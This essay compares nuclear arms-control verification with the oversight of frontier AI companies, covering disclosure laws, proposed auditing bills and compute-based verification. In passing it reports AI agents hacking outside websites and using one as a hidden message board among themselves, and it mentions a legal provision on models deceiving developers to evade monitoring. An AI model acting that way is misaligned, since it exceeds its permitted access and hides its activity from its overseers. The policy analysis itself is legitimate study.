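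One solution is to take the measurements but show the inspectors only whether the warhead passes. The two sides agree on properties that a warhead must have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. A computer analyses the radiation and turns on a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment of this kind from 1996 to 2002. However, a fake with enough plutonium would pass. The host may also fear that the computer secretly stores the measurements, and the inspectors may fear that the host has programmed it to show green.

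Another solution is to compare the object with a warhead that both sides accept as real. Inspectors could pick one from a deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to make the comparison without recording the secret measurements. The host secretly loads a set of detectors with starting counts, then shines neutrons through the object onto them. The host chooses the starting counts so that each detector's total will come to an agreed figure, such as 1,000, if the object is genuine.

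| Detector | Secret starting count | Real warhead adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| B | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,150 |
| C | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 700 | 900 |

The inspectors see only the totals. Random variation would move a total of 1,000 by about 32 (its square root), so readings of 1,150 and 900 would be suspicious. If every total is close to 1,000, the inspectors learn that the objects match but nothing about their design, because any design would give the same result.

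A dishonest host could set the detectors' starting counts so that a fake warhead would pass. The host therefore has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors toss a coin to decide which set to use on the accepted warhead and which on the object they are testing. A set prepared for a fake has an even chance of being used on the accepted warhead, where it would give the wrong totals. After five rounds, the host has only a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection.

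Researchers have made the method work on arrangements of metal cubes, but no arms control treaty has used it. If the starting counts are wrong, even through an honest mistake, the totals are no longer uniform and may reveal something about the host's design.

### When an inspection reveals too much

Inspectors can also learn secrets beyond what they are there to verify. Austin Long, a former Defense Department official, told the Council on Foreign Relations for *Nukes Without Limits* that New START's inspections had helped American and Russian intelligence understand each other's forces.

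States seldom agree to limit weapons, even though an agreement would save both sides money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main reason is that monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side could gain by using what it learned to attack or to build better weapons.

In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. If we leave out the discount that the model applies to future benefits, the first state keeps its promise when

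[λ + *τ*(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that monitoring detects the attempt. *G* is what the state would gain from the new weapons, and *k* is what the attempt costs. *S* is the most the agreement can offer the state, which the state loses if the other side discovers the cheating.

If *G* is 100, *k* is 2, *S* is 40 and λ is 0.2, monitoring must have at least a 31 per cent chance of detecting an attempt to arm. If the state can arm faster, so that λ is 0.3, the minimum rises to 57 per cent. Suppose that inspections with more than a 50 per cent chance of detection would reveal so much that the monitoring side would rather attack. An agreement is then possible in the slower case but not in the faster one. If satellites alone had a 35 per cent chance of detection, an agreement in the slower case would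 need no inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman test these predictions on several negotiations:

| Subject | Could each side see enough from outside? | Would inspections expose other secrets? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes, spies and newspapers could follow construction | Inspections unnecessary | Limits without inspections |
| Armies and air forces, same years | No, countries could convert civilian aircraft and call up conscripts | Yes, Britain feared revealing how low its stocks were | No agreement |
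| SALT I, 1972 | Yes, with satellites | Inspections unnecessary | Limits without inspections |
| INF missiles, 1980–83 | No | Yes, on both sides | No agreement |
| INF missiles, 1985–87 | No | Much less than before | Ban with inspections |

In the first INF negotiations, the United States demanded inspections "anytime anywhere". American officials later realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into plants that worked on stealth technology. They then proposed permanent monitoring of a single factory, and devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving it was the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

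The Soviet leadership also changed its mind, concluding that the military was resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Secrecy had done more to spare the generals embarrassment at home than to protect the country from the United States.

Iraq shows what can happen when no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Inspectors needed to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that had hidden the weapons work, but that office also ran his personal security, the United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the visits, and senior American officials took this as evidence that it was still hiding something. Coe and Vaynman argue that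 full inspections would have prevented the 2003 invasion.

This explanation fits these cases well, but it depends on how dangerous officials believed inspections were, and such beliefs can change with politics. Soviet missile factories contained much the same kinds of secrets in 1987 as in 1983, but a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was more willing to let Americans see them.

Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the main obstacle is that China and Russia want to overturn the existing order and so do not share the American interest in stability. In Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals can reach an agreement without sharing aims or trusting each other, as long as each prefers the agreement to an arms race and can see that the other is complying. A state that expects to win the race cheaply might not prefer the agreement.

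### Did verification cause the cuts?

The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,187 at the start of 2026. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the great majority of the reduction happened in the 1990s, although officials often credit arms control agreements for it.

The timing of the American warhead cuts suggests that verification was not their main cause. The American stockpile fell from 22,217 warheads in 1989 to 10,979 in September 1994, according to the Department of Energy, but START's inspections could not begin until the treaty took effect that December. Many of the cuts followed President George H. W. Bush's announcement in September 1991 that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take others off its ships. Gorbachev made similar promises about a week later. Neither leader waited for a treaty or asked for inspections.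 The Soviet alliance in eastern Europe had already collapsed, which removed most of the reasons for nuclear artillery in Germany.

Verification may have helped indirectly. The two governments had been inspecting each other's missile bases under the INF Treaty since 1988 and had signed START two months before Bush's announcement, so each knew the other was prepared to accept limits. But *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) describes how many former supporters of binding treaties came to favour voluntary openness and joint projects as ways to reduce the nuclear danger as relations improved in the 1990s, because they expected faster results.

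Nobody verified the promises of 1991, so outsiders still cannot say how many short-range warheads Russia destroyed, and the figure of 1,794 for its current stock is an estimate.

Cuts to long-range weapons went differently because the two governments tied them to limits that each could check. New START's limit of 1,550 warheads was 74 per cent below START's limit of 6,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. This figure somewhat overstates the reduction, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead even if it carried many weapons. Still, from 2011 each country had regular evidence that the other was not rebuilding, which an informal agreement between presidents could not have provided. Political change explains the start of the cuts better than verification does, but verification gave both governments a reason not to reverse them.

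### After New START

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. In September 2025 it offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for a year after they expired. The United States did not reply, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons are not limited by any treaty for the first time since 1972, and warns that worst-case planning could now drive both sides to expand their arsenals.

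The United States and Russia could quickly deploy more nuclear weapons because they have warheads in storage and missiles with room to carry them. Knox (2026) estimates in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* that the two countries could deploy hundreds of additional weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. New START's ban on interfering with satellites has also ended. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that if someone blinds an early-warning satellite, analysts might now suspect that an attack has begun.

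Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, defended letting the treaty lapse by saying that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reported. Washington wants to include China, which refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. Because the US government did not cite fear of inspections, Coe and Vaynman's theory explains little about its decision. The theory may help explain China's reluctance, since a small force has more to lose if inspectors reveal where it is.

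New START's counting rules would also work badly for China. Perhaps 34 of China's roughly 620 warheads are deployed, so a treaty that counted only deployed warheads would miss almost the whole arsenal. A useful limit would have to cover storage sites, where inspectors would need to identify warheads using methods that no treaty has yet used.

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the meeting could be a starting point but that there was no reason to expect negotiations soon, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026). In December the Arms Control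 Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) confirmed that no negotiations were under way. It proposed that the five longest-established nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces while they talk.

Governments are also publishing less about their nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, call this trend worrisome and note that the end of New START removed official data on American and Russian deployments from public debate.

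| Country | What the government discloses about its stockpile | Estimated usable warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Latest official total is for September 2023 (3,748) | 3,700 |
| Russia | No total; deployment data ended with New START's exchanges | 4,400 |
| China | Essentially nothing | 620 |
| France | Said in early 2026 that it would stop giving figures | 290 |
| United Kingdom | A ceiling of 260; no deployment figures since 2021 | 225 |
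| India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea | Essentially nothing | 190, 170, 90 and 60 |

Official warhead totals sometimes tell rivals little that they could not have estimated themselves. Before the United States revealed in 2010 that it had 5,113 warheads, two outside analysts had estimated 5,200, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile*. But a government can dismiss an outside estimate more easily than its own figure. When the Obama administration disclosed that it had dismantled only 109 warheads in 2015, the fewest since it took office, critics could contrast that number with its stated aim of disarmament. The Federation of American Scientists' *Updated Nuclear Stockpile Figures Declassified* called the release a triumph of transparency for this reason.

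The US government has also withheld evidence about whether it needs new warhead parts. The National Nuclear Security Administration often says it must make new plutonium cores for warheads because the old ones are ageing. Congress ordered a study of how the plutonium is ageing, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has questioned the plans for new cores, asked for the unclassified summary. The agency released it in July 2026 with all the contents blacked out, according to the group's *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026).

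## Is AI development open to the same failure?

The redacted plutonium study at least concerned a government programme, and Congress had the power to order the study. Private companies build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, mainly with money from investors and customers. No legislature approves a requirement for a new model or votes on the money to train it. Each step of the argument about secret weapons programmes therefore needs checking before anyone applies it to these companies.

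### What developers keep private

Once a company releases a model, anyone with an account can test it. Outsiders know much less about unreleased models. A company's staff may test one for months and use it for their own research or programming, which is known as internal deployment.

Companies also control much of what outsiders learn about accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A month later the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Navy managers had dismissed warnings about the A-12 in much the same way, but that programme was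 classified. Ordinary business confidentiality was apparently enough to keep OpenAI's warnings private until journalists heard of them.

The New York Times published its story the same day that OpenAI and five other companies signed an accord with President Trump. According to Basu, the one-page document calls for four levels of checks, including reviews by outside evaluators and independent supervision by company boards. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Governments have also begun to give regulators legal powers over AI developers.

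Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its planned share sale also warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning is too general to help anyone judge a particular model.

Some AI work for governments is classified in the ordinary way. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but described the work only in general terms. If the Pentagon runs any of this work as a special access programme, it must notify the defence committees, just as it would for a weapon. The committees can then question what the Pentagon is buying, but this gives them little influence over how a company trains its models. By September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. A $200 million contract is less than 1 per cent of that, so Congress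 could cancel it without slowing the company much.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

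They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. The first official announcement came on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to upgrade faster.

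Anthropic had published other cryptographic results the same year. In July it described two attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), on 30 November it published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new standards, after showing it to the government and a group of outside cryptographers.

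| Finding | Does it affect systems in use? | What the public was told | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a shortened version of the AES cipher (July) | No | How both attacks work | The HAWK attack by running it on a weakened version; the AES attack with more expert effort |
| Attack on lattice cryptography (November) | Not in practice | The research papers | The whole argument; independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical |
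| Weaknesses in unnamed algorithms (December) | Yes | That they exist and are mathematical | Almost nothing |

Anthropic published the results that could do little harm and held back the one that might help an attacker, which supports the companies' explanation. Hiding the methods is as defensible as hiding the design of Chevaline's decoys.

The case for hiding the dates is weaker. Publishing them would let outsiders check whether the companies reported the weaknesses promptly, but it might also show rivals how fast the models are improving. British ministers gave a similar reason for not publishing Chevaline's yearly spending.

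Outsiders do not know how serious the weaknesses are. Neither the companies nor the government has explained whether the flaws merely undermine some mathematical assumptions or break the algorithms completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). The best outside confirmation comes from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who told reporters that the discovery was new and "valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). But his agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

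In its technical guidance, the NSA suggests a larger version of RSA, a common encryption method, as a stopgap for systems that cannot upgrade yet. This is weak evidence that the agency does not think the larger version is already broken, because it would be unlikely to recommend a version it thought was.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which rumours spread quickly, cryptocurrencies plunged and even security experts struggled to tell how bad the threat was. On 2 December the NSA told operators of sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their upgrades, while also declaring with two other agencies that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements could be true, since replacing encryption takes years, but they sounded contradictory to people who could not see the evidence. A US official eventually told reporters, "People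 don't need to hoard food."

Voters had argued about the missile gap with similarly little evidence. This time the government reassured the public within days, whereas Eisenhower could not explain his doubts about the gap without discussing the U-2.

### The NSA as an overseer

Some checks on the companies remained despite the secrecy. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of it.

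The agency has apparently slowed research as well. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered work on cryptography at its request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One said that Anthropic had been waiting since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. In the joint statement, the companies defended their testing and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries, but they did not mention a pause. If the anonymous sources are right, a customer who read only the statement would not have learned that the research had stopped.

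The NSA has the expertise and access that most members of Congress lacked during the Cold War. But it also breaks codes, so it could benefit from a weakness that nobody else knows about. It is considering a rule that would give it the first look at any significant AI-assisted code-breaking result. So far it has told people to stop using vulnerable systems, which makes the weaknesses less useful for spying, and there is no public evidence that it has put spying first. However, outsiders could not easily tell if it did, and they cannot judge whether it had good reasons for holding back a model or whether it treats competing companies alike.

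The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had full access too, and used its power to press for more warheads. An overseer's aims affect what it looks for, so an agency that specialises in codes may pay less attention to other dangers in the same AI model.

Stricter secrecy could also leave fewer people able to find mistakes. The NSA is considering whether to require American security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry. AI companies employ many foreign experts, and an anonymous source said some could lose access to their own research. Governments have rarely restricted theoretical science in this way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government should decide who sees such work, but he called encryption "a little bit of special case".

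### What overbuilding could mean for AI

No official document sets out how capable an AI model needs to be, so critics cannot compare a model with its purpose in the way that Schwartz compared the American arsenal with the needs of deterrence. A company could still overbuild by buying more computing capacity than its customers will pay to use, or by creating dangerous abilities that its customers do not need.

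Excess capacity in AI is mostly a financial problem. The Strategic Air Command did not have to sell its warheads, but an AI company that overestimates demand loses money, and investors can refuse to give it more. They may be slow to refuse when they expect enormous profits. Anthropic's prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion.

Outsiders can also watch large data centres being built. The sites are visible in satellite images and need building permits and a lot of electricity, so researchers can estimate their size without the owners' help.

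The size of a data centre does not show what the models inside it can do. Satellites could not see the warheads inside a missile silo, and a photograph of a data centre reveals even less, because the same building can run a customer-service chatbot and, a few hours later, search for flaws in encryption.

The cryptography findings are a better example of possible overbuilding. Few customers need to break widely used encryption, and both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with it. Nobody is known to have asked for this ability, which probably came with a general improvement in mathematics that customers do want. OpenAI also built more hacking capability than it was ready to sell to everyone. It announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest features,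 according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

An extra warhead costs money, so an auditor looking for waste might find it. If an AI model gains a dangerous ability along with a useful one at no extra cost, the dangerous ability won't appear in any budget, and investors who control spending carefully could miss it.

They may also have little reason to look. Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $20 billion but has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that costs other people $5 trillion. The expected cost to others is $50 billion, so the release does more harm than good on average unless customers gain over $30 billion from it. But the developer cannot lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $1 trillion, its expected loss is only $10 billion, and the release looks profitable.

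This is a reason to want outside checks on AI, but it does not depend on secrecy. A company could publish the 1 per cent estimate and still prefer to release the model. AI companies also talk openly about building superintelligence, and in September Trump ordered the federal government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". Competition and expected profit can explain why developers keep going, just as Ellsberg thought that profit alone was enough to get weapons built. Like the nuclear arsenal, AI development has no agreed end point, because nobody has said how much capability would be enough.

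### Guessing what China has

Beliefs about a rival already influence AI policy in the United States and China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, and Trump described the release as a wake-up call for American industry. In April Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should recognise the gaps in its AI and become self-reliant in advanced chips and basic software. In July the White House opened *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) by declaring that the United States was in a race for "global dominance".

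Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build human-level AI or superintelligence, and that American talk of such a race could help to start one. If he is right, Americans who believe in the race are mistaken about Chinese intentions, and measuring Chinese models accurately would not correct that mistake. The Soviet officials who believed that the United States was seeking superiority had a similar problem.

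Americans have better evidence about Chinese AI than they had about Soviet missiles. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so American researchers could run the model themselves. This showed the minimum that DeepSeek could do. But a Chinese company can keep a stronger model private, as American companies do, and worst-case estimates are about these unreleased models.

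One of the people who spoke to Reuters said the cryptography pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those numbers, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the lead. But the 90-day figure is rough, and it describes models in general rather than their code-breaking ability. The calculation also assumes that Chinese researchers kept working on similar attacks throughout the pause, and no public evidence shows whether they did.

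Fear of China has led people to opposite conclusions. Some intelligence officials worry that China could steal the American work, according to VandeHei, which is a reason to do less of it or guard it more closely. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks American restrictions will fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway. During the missile gap, high estimates of the Soviet force were nearly always used to argue for more American missiles, but with AI a worst-case estimate has also been used to argue for slowing down.

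Both sides agree on upgrading encryption. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later, which justifies a quick upgrade even if nobody knows how advanced those adversaries are. Better encryption also threatens no one, so unlike a new missile it gives a rival little reason to build more. The wider race is harder to address. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes the administration's new AI task force, which is led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. In his statement on the encryption findings, Clayton promised to ensure "America's leadership" as well as safety.

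### Where the nuclear comparison fails

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison with nuclear weapons, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a bomb. This weakens the claim that managers inflate requirements, since a product with thousands of uses has no single requirement to inflate. General use also weakens the claim that secrecy removes outside checks, but only for released models. Millions of people use them and can report faults, whereas nobody outside the government could try out SIOP-62.

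Private ownership puts some checks on AI companies that a secret weapons programme lacks. A company has to persuade investors, and an employee who tells a reporter about ignored warnings usually risks a job or a lawsuit, not the prison sentence that could follow from revealing a warhead design. But Congress could have stopped the Minuteman missile by refusing to fund it, and it cannot do that to a company with other sources of money. Private ownership therefore makes AI development less comparable to weapons programmes with secret budgets, but it does less to reduce the concern about missing oversight.

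Software is also easy to copy. The Soviet Union needed four years to build a plutonium bomb after its spies obtained the design, but someone who stole a frontier model's weights would have the finished product, though running many copies would still take a lot of chips. This strengthens the case for keeping the weights secret and makes it harder to verify any limit on who has a model. It has less effect on the argument that overseers should know what the model can do, because they can learn that without having a copy of the weights.

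Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments would struggle to stop AI from spreading, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. Soghoian makes the same point about cryptography: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." If they are right, secrecy delays the spread of AI methods less than it delayed the spread of the bomb, but reduces outsiders' ability to check the work just as much.

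Because there is nothing to count in AI development, overbuilding is harder to prove, but worst-case estimates are more likely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) keeps part of the nuclear comparison and argues that states can deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. For this to work, each state must know how close its rivals are. The US government heard about the encryption weaknesses because American companies chose to report them, and a foreign government could not rely on being told.

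## Transparency and verification for AI

A government worried about a rival's AI needs evidence it can check for itself. To oversee AI companies at home, its legislature could rely on an honest auditor with access to them, and truthful published reports might be enough for customers. California, New York and the European Union have passed disclosure laws, and Congress is considering bills that would give outsiders access to the companies, but rival governments have not begun to inspect each other's AI.

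### What companies must disclose

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have made developers liable for some harms and created a state board to oversee frontier models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, Newsom agreed that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe" but wanted rules based on better evidence about how AI was developing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the later bills' focus on transparency partly to this dispute.

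Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell California's emergency office about a critical safety incident. They must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of risks from internal deployment. The state can fine a company for making false statements or breaking its own framework. But each company writes its own framework, and the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to examine the model.

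New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

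Published frameworks let outsiders compare companies' promises and notice when one of them weakens. They do not show whether staff keep the promises.

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator more access. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Most of this information goes to officials, not the public. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the developer. But the Act excludes research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, so it may not cover much internal deployment.

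Whether an AI company must report an incident depends heavily on how the law defines one. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked a German website and used it as a message board for each other. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials learned of this weeks before it became public and "kept it under wraps". California's law might not have required them to report it. Under that law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count without any harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a draft federal bill drops the requirement of actual harm but omits the deception provision.

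Employees may reveal what a company does not report. SB 53 protects staff who work on catastrophic risks if they warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a serious danger, but not if they warn a newspaper. According to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and one of them said they believed it was for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". This is one side's account, and the public cannot check it, but an investigator with access to the company's records could.

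In the A-12 affair, an admiral blocked a warning. This suggests that employees who warn their superiors need both protection and someone outside the chain of command who can act on the warning.

### Who would check the companies

On 3 December 2026 the White House published deadlines for the six companies that had signed President Trump's September accord. Each will hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because the companies hire the auditors, an auditor who is too critical may not be rehired.

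Three bills in Congress would go further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). They differ on who should do the checking.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who examines the models | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer | No |
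| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | The developer | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | The developer; the Commission may also evaluate | Yes, within the EU |
| September accord | Voluntary | An auditor whom the company hires | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations | Yes, and release requires approval |
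| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, just seven weeks after the discussion draft it came from, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan published a revised version in November without Obernolte's formal support. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how private verification would have worked in the July version:

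1. The regulator licenses verification organisations.
2. Each of the very largest developers retains one of them for continuing assessment.
3. The verifier can see unredacted records at any time.
4. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
5. The Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding.

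This would give someone with access a direct channel to someone who can stop the work, which the A-12's cost analyst did not have.

But the developer would choose and pay its verifier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, so a verifier that upset one of them might lose a fifth of its possible customers. The bill's sponsors anticipated the problem and told GAO to report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. Having the regulator assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on all the companies would be a stronger safeguard.

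Some of the likely verifiers may already depend on the industry. In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks signed a public statement calling Anthropic unsafe. He then wrote that numerous AI safety groups had privately agreed but felt they could not sign "without risking relationships or future funding", as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Hendrycks was promoting the statement, so he had a reason to stress its support. But if he is right, a licence alone would not make such groups independent.

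The July version of FRONTIER also had a loose standard. Verifiers were to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That standard does count harm to outsiders, which a company's own profit calculation can leave out. But expected benefits are as easy to inflate as the needs of deterrence were, and a developer could defend almost any model by predicting that it would cure enough diseases.

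*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues for private verifiers because good tests for catastrophic risk do not exist yet and someone has to invent them. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that with so few companies to evaluate, government evaluators could be faster and more independent. It also warns that a rule requiring evaluation before release is only as strong as the evaluating agency's ability to keep up. That agency would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department.

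The SAFE AI Act relies on government oversight. Evaluators inside the companies would test models before they are deployed, whether internally or publicly. Of the measures in the table, this most directly addresses the problem of powerful models that outsiders never see. CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or how much computing power it uses to develop them. Representative Celeste Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

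Government evaluators would not depend on the companies for money, but they could still come to share the companies' aims, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy came to share the aims of the programme it oversaw. The Commerce Department also exists partly to promote American business. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role, promoting nuclear power while regulating it, which is partly why Congress split the commission up in 1974.

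A second overseer with a different interest could reduce this danger. A state regulator might do for AI what the Navy did when it criticised the Strategic Air Command's plans. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but none of the three bills would now override stronger state laws. California may soon test whether a state can play this role. A report that Newsom commissioned proposed independent monitors inside AI companies and state powers to order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will start work on its recommendations in January.

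A bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would let federal evaluators ask a developer how much of its research was completed by AI systems without human review. A competent reviewer could see cause for alarm in such figures, as in the A-12's monthly cost reports, without learning how the product works.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Even if that estimate is several times too high, there is a real possibility that the models the evaluators were meant to check would be built before the evaluators started work.

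### What a rival could count

American evaluators might reassure Congress but not China, which has no reason to trust them. A rival needs something it can measure itself, and computing power is the most promising candidate.

Suppose a country declares 100,000 AI chips, and foreign inspectors confirm the number. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run uses about 40 per cent of that. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so in that time the chips can perform

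100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

Nobody could have trained a larger model on those chips in those 90 days, whatever software they used. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the chips could have trained one model with about three times that many operations, or three models just below the threshold. A rival that knew this limit would not need to plan for a model ten times larger, whereas American forecasters in 1957 had no such limit for Soviet missiles.

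The ceiling depends on what inspectors assume. An unusually efficient team might use more than 40 per cent of the chips' capacity. Inspectors who wanted to be certain would assume 100 per cent, which raises the ceiling to almost 8 × 10²⁶. Many chips also perform about twice as many operations a second when they work with less precise numbers. An agreement would therefore have to specify how to calculate the ceiling.

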